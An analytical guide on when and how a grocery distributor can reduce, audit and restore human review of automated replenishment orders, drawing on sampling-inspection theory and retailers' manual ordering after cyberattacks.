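They solved this by assuming that the model is less accurate than it seems until there is enough evidence. The distributor could do the same by reviewing each group of products until it can rule out that the chance of improving a line is above the threshold. By the rule of three, that takes about 84 reviewed lines without an improvement. If planners could improve 6% of a supplier's lines, that supplier would have only a 0.6% chance of passing the test by luck.

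Imdahl and colleagues include the value of learning when they set the threshold, whereas the talk's formula has no term for it. They treat the choice as a newsvendor problem, like the strawberry store's decision about how much to order. The firm balances automating too little, which wastes planners' time and lets them make harmful changes, against automating too much, which loses planners' improvements and the data needed to retrain the predictor. Counting the lost data lowers the threshold, so planners see more lines.

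A simple way to include the value of what the firm learns from reviewing a line, v, is to subtract it in the numerator, which makes the threshold (s + c − v)/(p + s). Suppose that without 1,000 extra reviews a week, the share of improvements the distributor's predictor keeps would gradually fall from 48% to 43%. The distributor would lose nine improvements a week, worth $540 in total, so v is 54 cents per extra review and the threshold falls from 3.6% to 2.7%. In practice v is hard to estimate, and it differs between lines. Another review of bottled water, for example, would barely improve the predictor.

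The value of learning also falls as data accumulate. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, studied a similar case, in which a lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. The best policy is lenient at first, accepting some applicants who look slightly unprofitable, and becomes stricter as results come in. For the distributor, the threshold for a new supplier or product should therefore start low and rise towards 3.6% as planners review more of its lines.

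Imdahl and colleagues report that their models maintained their performance over time on the manufacturer's data, even though the data changed substantially and the automated orders gave the models no new outcomes to learn from. Another firm can't assume the same result, especially if it automates more or its products change faster.

### Reviewing some low-scoring decisions at random

Even a well-chosen threshold leaves some lines that planners never see. The firm should send a random sample of these for review, because the reasons for their low scores may stop being true.

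The best evidence for this comes from customs inspection. Kim and colleagues used import records from three African countries whose officers had inspected nearly everything, so they knew what any choice of inspections would have found. They simulated a system that inspected 10% of goods and retrained itself every week. One version always picked the most suspicious goods, while the other chose a tenth of its inspections (1% of all goods) at random.

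| Country | Share of attainable revenue, most suspicious goods only | Share with a tenth of inspections at random |
|---|---|---|
| M | 59.6% | 61.5% |
| N | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| T | 15.6% | 56.7% |

In country T, some goods quickly began coming from different countries, and the system that selected inspections only by predicted fraud didn't keep up. In the other two countries, random inspection made little difference but didn't reduce revenue. More sophisticated methods of choosing the exploratory inspections raised the result for country T by only about one more percentage point, so a firm can start with simple random selection.

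Adding 160 random lines a week to the 1,600 that the predictor picks would cost the distributor about $240 more a week. Each random line represents about 52 that nobody checks, so the distributor could estimate how many improvements it is missing from the number planners make in the random lines. It expects planners to improve about two of the 160, and expects to miss about 94 improvements a week elsewhere. If planners found four improvements a week in the random lines over three months, the number missed would be nearer 210 a week, and the predictor would need retraining. The distributor could also use the random lines as part of its audit sample for detecting faults.

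Random selection can favor some lines over others. Revelas and colleagues propose investigating insurance claims at random but in proportion to their predicted chance of fraud, so that a claim with a 2% chance is twice as likely to be picked as one with a 1% chance. In their simulations, this method learned the true pattern of fraud, while investigating only the most suspicious claims sometimes failed to. Weighting would give the distributor more data about lines just below the threshold, where a small error in the score changes the decision. But it would rarely pick lines that the predictor has wrongly scored near zero, so the distributor should choose at least some lines with equal chances.

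In theory, the case for random review is weaker if nothing ever changes. In Wei's model, where the true success rate is fixed, a lender who values early profits more than later ones should eventually stop lending to a group with poor results, but one who cares only about the average over an unlimited future should always keep some chance of lending to it. Supply chains do change, which strengthens the case for random review even for a firm that wants its profits soon.

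Planners shouldn't know which lines were selected at random. If they do, they may skim those lines because the predictor predicts no improvement from review, and their approvals will then seem to confirm its scores.

### Blind spots and serious errors

The predictor estimates whether a planner would improve an order, not whether the order is wrong. If planners never check pack sizes, they have never corrected the rice, and the predictor will give similar lines a low score. Random review won't fix this if the same planners check the randomly chosen lines in the same way. The distributor could have a specialist compare a few of those lines with the product record and the supplier's price list.

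The predictor also reproduces any bias in how the firm measures improvement. Because the log omits the sales lost when a planner cuts an order too far, a predictor trained on it would send planners more lines that they are likely to cut. The predictor may also go out of date when people leave. If one buyer's contacts explain most of the improvements to dairy orders, the predictor will keep sending dairy lines to the buyer's replacement, who doesn't have those contacts.

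Serious errors are too rare for the predictor to learn much about them. With the hard limit in place, the distributor's planners would catch about six a year if they reviewed all 520,000 lines, and make more than 9,000 ordinary improvements. If serious errors are no more common among the lines the predictor picks than among the rest, planners who see 16% of lines will catch about one of those six.

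The 3.6% threshold does not account for serious errors, an omission that matters most before the hard limit is in place. Until then, one line in 10,000 contains a $20,000 error that planners would catch 60% of the time, so reviewing a line prevents an average loss of $1.20 on top of any ordinary improvement. Subtracting that from the cost of review lowers the threshold to 1.6%. The average line has a 1.8% chance of improvement, so it is worth reviewing. Once the limit is in place, review prevents only 24 cents of such losses per line, and the threshold is 3.2%. The distributor should therefore install the hard limit before it lets a predictor decide which lines planners see.

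## How to phase review out and bring it back

Reducing review in stages, starting with one group of products, is safer than ending it all on one day. A firm that ends it all at once finds out whether it was right only when the losses arrive, and by then the planners may have moved to other jobs. It is also safer to decide beforehand what would bring review back, because a manager who has just reported the savings will be tempted to explain away the first bad week.

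### Four stages

The distributor, with its 10,000 order lines a week, could move each group of products through four stages.

| Stage | Entry test | Who signs | Limits in force | What sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Planners approve every line | None; new, changed or restored software starts here | Planning manager | Maximum quantity per line and total spending per day | An outage or untrustworthy data, which means ordering by hand |
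| 2. Planners approve selected lines, and the rest go straight out | The software has met its acceptance criteria | Planning manager and finance | The same, plus an alert for missing or very small orders | A serious error that passes the limits, two faults in a week's random checks, or an untested software change |
| 3. Every line goes out unless a planner objects within three hours | A live trial shows that approving the selected lines no longer pays | Head of supply chain | The same; a line above a limit still waits for approval | The same, or a day when nobody watched |
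| 4. Planners check only a random audit sample | A busy season at stage 3 in which objections were worth less than the planner's time | The executive whose budget bears the losses | The same, plus a spending limit for each supplier | The same, or a missed audit or manual ordering drill |

Some products should never reach stage 4. If planners' changes to promotions keep adding more value than the planners' time costs, promotions should stay at stage 2, where the review threshold determines which lines planners see, even after bottled water has moved to a later stage.

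At stage 3, the software would list the day's 2,000 lines at 8 a.m. and send them at 11, an hour before the suppliers' deadline. One planner would watch for those three hours, at a cost of $675 a week. Reading down the list would achieve little, because the planner would have only about five seconds a line. A repeated fault would be easier to spot on a screen that shows total spending by supplier, the largest changes since last week and any products that have dropped out of the order.

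An order that goes out because nobody objected has not been reviewed, so stage 3 does not satisfy a law that requires a person to decide. A lack of objections is also weak evidence that the orders are right, since the planner may not have looked at them. The distributor should keep planting errors during the window to see how many the planner stops.

Restoring review should be easier than reducing it. The people who approve less review should answer for the losses and should not earn a bonus from the savings. The planner on duty should be able to restore review without anyone else's approval, because a false alarm costs only $1,500 for a week of full review of a group of 1,000 lines.

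More review won't help with faults that planners never check for, such as wrong pack sizes. For those, the distributor should stop the affected orders, correct the product records and tighten the spending limit.

Amazon removed people from similar decisions over several years. The Los Angeles Times (2018) reported that an initiative called "hands off the wheel" moved demand forecasting, ordering and price negotiation to algorithms. Employees could override the software at first, but Amazon later discouraged this, according to PYMNTS. TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters* reports that the initiative eventually covered the whole retail organisation. Discouraging overrides is a risky way to phase out review, because a planner who thinks changes are unwelcome may also keep quiet about a real fault. A firm can instead drop the approval step for products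 that have passed a test and leave planners free to object.

### Starting with one group of products

The first group to go without review should have frequent deliveries, orders that the firm can still cancel and losses that fall on the firm itself. For the distributor, that might be tinned food at one warehouse, about 1,000 lines a week. If something goes wrong, one planner can review the group again in 33 hours a week, whereas restoring review for every product would take 333 hours. Planners still review tinned food at the other warehouses, so the distributor can compare waste and shortages with and without review on the same products in the same weeks.

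A single group is too small to show that serious errors are rare. At 1,000 lines a week, a test of 50,000 lines would take almost a year, so that evidence has to come from shadow running across all products. The first group tests practical matters, such as whether alerts reach somebody who can act on them, whether the limits block too many good orders, and whether suppliers still phone the planner when a crop fails.

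The trial should include:

- the busiest weeks of the year
- a large promotion and the week after it, when demand often drops
- a public holiday that moves delivery days
- a change of pack size or supplier
- a major delivery that arrives late or not at all
- an update to the software
- a fortnight when the most experienced planner is away

A group that enters stage 2 in February will not go through a Christmas season for ten months. The distributor can reduce review before then, but it should plan to return the group to stage 1 for its first December. Planners can then record what they would have changed, and the distributor can use those records to decide whether to review the next December in full. The distributor can rehearse some of the other events on a copy of its data.

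Before stage 2, the distributor also needs to know what else planners do while they review orders. *The pitfalls of automating replenishment ordering and how to avoid them* (2012), by a co-founder of the ordering software company RELEX Solutions, gives two examples. People who order by hand sometimes notice that a product's listed size is wrong, while an automated system accepts the bad data. People also decide "on the fly" which products to stock, dropping one that seems out of season or trying another that looks promising. These jobs will stop when review does unless someone takes them over. Planners could spend two weeks noting everything they do besides changing quantities, and the distributor could then assign each task to a named person.

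### Dodge's plan for factory inspection

Factories have long used a rule that reduces checking when quality is good and restores it when quality falls. The statistician Harold Dodge published it in 1943 for goods coming off a production line. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, sets out the procedure:

1. Check every item until i items in a row are clean.
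2. Then check only a random fraction, f, of the items.
3. As soon as a checked item is bad, return to step 1.

If a share p of all items is bad, the share that inspectors check in the long run is:

F = f ÷ [f + (1 − f)(1 − p)ⁱ]

If the distributor sets i at 300 and f at 5%, and 0.5% of its lines are bad, full checking lasts for about 700 lines before planners find 300 clean ones in a row. Sampling then lasts for an average of 4,000 lines before they find a bad one, and they check 200 of those. In total, they check 900 of every 4,700 lines, or 19%. If 2% of lines are bad, full checking lasts for about 21,400 lines and sampling for only 1,000, so planners check 96% of all lines.

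| Share of lines that are bad | Share checked | Weekly cost of checking | Bad lines that go out, as a share of all lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7% | $1,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.5% | 19% | $2,900 | 0.40% |
| 1% | 52% | $7,800 | 0.48% |
| 2% | 96% | $14,400 | 0.08% |

Fewer bad lines go out when 2% are bad than when 0.5% are, because at 2% planners check almost everything. With these settings, the last column never exceeds about 0.5%, whatever the fault rate. Dodge called this maximum the average outgoing quality limit. The limit depends on inspectors noticing and correcting every fault in the items they check.

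The plan depends heavily on what counts as bad. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) explains that inspectors must be able to classify each unit as defective or not. The distributor's planners can improve 1.8% of its lines, often only slightly. If the distributor counted all of those lines as bad, the plan would keep 92% of lines under review indefinitely, at a cost of almost $14,000 a week. The distributor should count only faults, meaning orders that are wrong because of bad data or a broken calculation.

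ASTM's *Standard Practice for Single- and Multi-Level Continuous Sampling of a Stream* (2011), which preserves most of an older US military standard, includes Dodge's plan. It covers data and records as well as manufactured goods. To use it, a firm needs a process capable of stable quality, quick and easy checks, and enough staff nearby to resume full checking rapidly. Full checking resumes after a fault, a significant change to the process, or an interruption of more than three operating days. The distributor would therefore go back to checking every order after a software update or a long outage, even if every recent order looked fine.

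The ASTM standard also requires a separate inspector to recheck a sample of the items that the crew passes during full inspection. If that inspector finds a fault, the crew must restart its count of clean items. If full inspection continues too long without reaching the required run of clean items, the supplier must fix the process, and the customer can stop accepting the goods. Likewise, a distributor that has kept one product group at stage 1 for months should stop looking for a clean run and find out what is wrong with the software or its data.

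### Where orders differ from factory items

Dodge's calculations assume that the process is under "statistical control". Derman, Johns and Lieberman, in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, define this as every item having the same chance of being defective, independently of the others. Orders often break both conditions, since one wrong price file can put errors in 300 order lines after months without a fault.

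Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still guarantees a limit without this assumption, but a different one. In Hryniewicz's notation it is:

(1/f − 1) ÷ (1/f + i)

For the distributor, that is 19/320, or 5.9%, nearly 12 times the original limit. The rate would get that high only if, by extraordinary bad luck, every line was clean while planners were checking everything and every line was bad once they switched to sampling. Hryniewicz cites an objection that only an "evil demon" trying to outsmart the inspector would produce this pattern. In ordering, however, ordinary causes can produce a mild version of it. Planners who read every line also correct product records as they go, and when they stop, the records start to become less accurate. The fault rate measured under full review may therefore understate the later rate.

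Faults in orders can also show up late. A planner may not learn that an order was too large until the lorry arrives. If that takes two weeks, another 20,000 lines will have gone out by then. The distributor should count faults that are visible on the order itself, such as a duplicated line, separately from faults that appear only in later waste, shortages or returns. Only the first count can trigger a return to review on the same day.

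Missed faults weaken the plan in two ways, because the bad line goes out and sampling continues as if the line had been clean. Suppose 2% of lines are bad. If planners notice 60% of the faults in the lines they check, rather than all of them, the share of lines checked falls from 96% to 66%. The share of lines that go out bad rises from 0.08% to 1.2%, more than double the limit the plan was supposed to guarantee.

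A factory can slow its production line until inspectors are ready, but a distributor that holds back its orders will run out of stock. Instead, it could repeat last week's quantities for the affected products for a day or two while planners catch up. A distributor can often cancel an order it has already sent, so when an audit finds a fault, planners should check recent orders as well as upcoming ones.

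Going back to full checking after every fault is also disruptive, and Hryniewicz calls this rule the plan's weakest point. In 1951 Dodge and Torrey proposed a version that returns to full checking only if a second fault appears soon after the first. Another version adds a check of the next four items after a fault. For orders, the next four lines on the list may have nothing in common with the bad one. It makes more sense to check every line that shares the bad line's supplier, data file or unit of measure, and to restore full review of the group if a second fault appears.

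A firm that keeps moving in and out of full checking could adopt a stricter rule, proposed by Belyaev in 1975, that requires a longer clean run after each fault. If the distributor needs 300 clean lines and finds a fault at line 100, it must restart the count and reach 500 clean lines, the 200 it still needed plus another 300. Under this rule, a process with more than one bad line in 300 eventually stays under full checking permanently.

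### What a weekly audit can find

At stage 4, the distributor checks a random sample of 200 order lines each week. At two minutes per line, this costs $300. If 1 line in 100 is faulty and auditors notice 60% of faults, each check has a 0.6% chance of finding one, and the weekly sample has a 70% chance (1 − 0.994²⁰⁰) of finding at least one. If only 1 line in 1,000 is faulty, the weekly chance is 11%, and auditors will take about nine weeks on average to find the first fault.

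Larger samples soon become expensive. Auditors would have to check 5,000 lines a week, half of all orders, at a cost of $7,500, to have a 95% chance of finding a fault that affects 1 line in 1,000. They would need 250,000 lines, or 25 weeks of orders, for a serious error that affects 1 line in 50,000. Audits can catch widespread faults, but the distributor has to rely on hard limits for rare ones.

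The distributor's weekly audit budget of $1,500 pays for ten-minute checks of 200 lines. It could pay for two-minute checks of 1,000 lines instead. When 1 line in 1,000 is bad, the quick checks have a 45% chance of finding a fault, while the slow ones have at most an 18% chance, even if they miss nothing. But in a ten-minute check, a reviewer can also compare the pack size with the supplier's price list, which might reveal a kind of fault that no quick check would find. A mix of 750 quick checks and 50 slow ones costs the same and can find both kinds of fault.

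The distributor must also decide how many faults should bring review back. Suppose that 1 line in 500 is bad even in normal times. An audit of 200 quick checks will then find at least one fault in 21% of weeks, so if a single fault were enough, the distributor would return to full review about once every five weeks. The audit will find two or more faults in only 2.5% of normal weeks, but in 69% of weeks if the fault rate rises to 1 in 50. The distributor could therefore check related lines after one fault and restore review after two.

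A purely random sample of 200 lines would include only about 10 promotions. If 1 promotion in 10 were bad, those 10 checks would have a 46% chance of finding a fault. Checking 50 promotions instead would raise the chance to 95%. If the audit samples some groups more heavily than others, the distributor must allow for that when estimating the overall fault rate.

Checking 40 lines every morning is better than checking 200 on a Friday. If a bad file spoils a fifth of Tuesday's orders, 40 checks before the suppliers' deadline are 99% likely to reveal a fault while there is still time to stop the orders. By Friday, many of the goods will have shipped.

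### How removal fails

Drift is easier to see in averages than in individual orders, each of which looks reasonable. Suppose sales of a product typically differ from the forecast by 30% in either direction. If the software starts forecasting 4% too high, nobody will notice from one product. But across 900 products the random differences mostly cancel, leaving a typical average error of about 1%, so a 4% error stands out. A heatwave can shift sales of every product at once, so one bad week is weak evidence of drift. Three or four bad weeks in the same direction are a good reason to restore review, though fixing the problem may require retraining the forecast.

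Corrupted data usually cause a sudden jump in many orders on the same morning, and those orders have something in common, such as a supplier or a unit of measure. Missing data are harder to notice. If one depot's sales file fails to arrive, the software may treat the gap as zero sales and order nothing, and nobody complains until the shelves are empty. The distributor can guard against this by counting the files and comparing their totals with those from the same day last week before it lets the software order.

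A silent software change happens when a supplier updates its product without telling the distributor, or when somebody changes a setting and forgets to record it. The distributor can detect this by saving 500 past situations and running them through the software every night. A fixed rule should give exactly the same quantities each time. A language-model agent's quantities vary from run to run, so the distributor has to compare their average and spread with those of earlier runs. If a difference can't be explained, the affected products should go back to stage 1. The distributor's contract should also require the software supplier to announce updates.

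The fourth failure is that the staff can no longer do the work. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, studied an accounting firm that had relied for years on software that automated one of its processes. When the firm switched to a less automated product, its accountants could no longer carry out the process, and the change disrupted the firm's work. The researchers found that reliance on the software had made staff complacent. Staff paid less attention to what the software was doing, did less to keep up their own knowledge, and checked its output less carefully. Each of these habits made them rely on the software more. Workers and managers may not notice the loss of skill while it is happening.

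This evidence comes from accountants at one firm, so it does not show how quickly planners lose their skills. But the accountants had kept their jobs and remained responsible for the results. People who are in charge of a task, or who approve it, may therefore still lose the ability to do it without the software.

Planners can forget some skills, such as filling in paper forms that suppliers no longer accept, but the distributor needs them to be able to judge whether an order is sensible and to work out a passable one themselves. A drill can test both abilities. Each planner gets the stock, recent sales and delivery times for 12 products, without the software's recommendations, and has two hours to calculate the orders. The distributor records how long each order takes and later compares the results with actual demand. If the average time per order rises from 10 minutes to 15, eight planners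 working full time could order about 1,300 lines a week by hand instead of 2,000.

### When firms had to order by hand

Several large companies have had to return to manual ordering after cyberattacks. These cases show what manual ordering costs and requires. They don't show that unreviewed decisions are dangerous, because they were outages. A firm whose planners approved every recommendation would have had the same problem, because it would have received none.

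In November 2024 attackers disabled systems at Blue Yonder, which provides forecasting, ordering and warehouse software. Morrisons, a British supermarket chain, switched to manual ordering, and many stores ran short of fruit and vegetables, according to The Stack's *Blue Yonder ransomware attack triggers potato shortages*. Morrisons warned wholesale and convenience customers that availability of some lines might fall to 60%. TechRepublic's *Starbucks, Supermarkets Targeted in Ransomware Attack* reports that Morrisons also used a backup system for its warehouses, and that one of its suppliers said chilled orders had been cancelled.

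Morrisons' main difficulty was probably a lack of information. Its chief executive, Rami Baitieh, said it had to shut down its warehouse system and could not see its stock of fresh food for several days, according to Reuters' *UK's Morrisons says cyber attack at technology provider dented Christmas sales* (2025). Even a skilled planner can't calculate an order without knowing what is in the warehouse. LBC (2025) reported in late January that Morrisons had found a workaround quickly but that product availability had not fully recovered. The company later built a new warehouse management system, according to The Grocer's *Morrisons builds new warehouse management system after Blue Yonder cyberattack*.

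After a cyberattack in April 2025, the retailer Marks & Spencer took many of its systems offline to contain the damage. Its *Interim Results for the 26 Weeks Ended 27 September 2025* (2025) describe how staff forecast, ordered and replenished stock manually. Food sales still grew by 7.8%, but the food business's profit margin fell from 5.1% to 2.0%. The company attributes most of the fall to price cuts and waste caused by allocating stock by hand, as it tried to keep shelves full and protect suppliers. At the earlier margin, the same sales would have earned roughly £140 million more, though new taxes explain part of the difference. Once the systems returned, waste fell and margins recovered. Full-year food profit was £444.5 million, down from £491.8 million (Marks & Spencer, 2026).

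M&S's experience also shows how much extra work returning to manual methods takes. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told a UK parliamentary hearing that shop staff had worked extra hours and in ways they had not used for 30 years (Business and Trade Sub-Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). He expected rebuilding the systems to take months, partly because people could at first work on them only inside a secure data centre. The company's general counsel advised other firms to make sure they could operate with pen and paper.

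Co-op, another British retailer, had paper procedures when attackers struck it the same month. For about two weeks, it used its continuity plans for work such as ordering food for its stores. Its general counsel, Dominic Kendal-Ward, told the Business and Trade Sub-Committee that the paper systems were there, "but it is about how often you test them". He said the most useful preparation had been agreeing how to make decisions under pressure. Co-op also had to decide which stores to supply first, including "lifeline" stores in places such as the Scottish islands, where customers can't easily shop elsewhere.

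Other firms had to work by hand for longer. United Natural Foods, an American distributor, used manual workarounds for about three weeks in 2025 and lost up to $400 million in sales, according to Food Ingredients First. Asahi, Japan's largest brewer, took orders in person, by phone and by fax after an attack that year. More than a month later its shipments were still at about 10% of normal, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

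For the distributor, the lesson from these cases is to prepare the data as well as the people. A workable fallback would include:

1. **A nightly copy of essential records.** It should hold current stock, orders on the way, recent sales and orders, and suppliers' phone numbers, on a system that an attack on the main network can't reach.
2. **A priority list.** Eight planners working full time can calculate about 2,000 of the 10,000 weekly lines. If the distributor's profit is as concentrated as it was at the spare-parts chain that Kesavan and colleagues studied, planners could cover most of it and repeat last week's quantities for everything else. Essential goods such as medicines should come first, whatever they earn.
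3. **Spending authority.** The automatic limits may be offline too, so a named person needs to approve large orders and keep a running total.
4. **A full rehearsal.** Once a year, the distributor should order one product group for a day with the software really switched off. The warehouse and a few suppliers should take part, because an order is useless if nobody can receive it. Attackers struck M&S around Easter and Blue Yonder shortly before Christmas, so the plan must also work in a busy week.

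When the software returns, it should start again at stage 1, and planners should approve every order until it has passed its tests again. Before it restarts, staff need to count the stock, because the system's records stopped while goods kept moving. They also need to correct the sales history. Suppose a product normally sells 100 cases a week but sold only 60 in each of the last three weeks because the shelves were half empty. Software that averages the last four weeks will forecast 70 cases and order too little, which could cause another shortage. The distributor should exclude those three weeks from the forecast.
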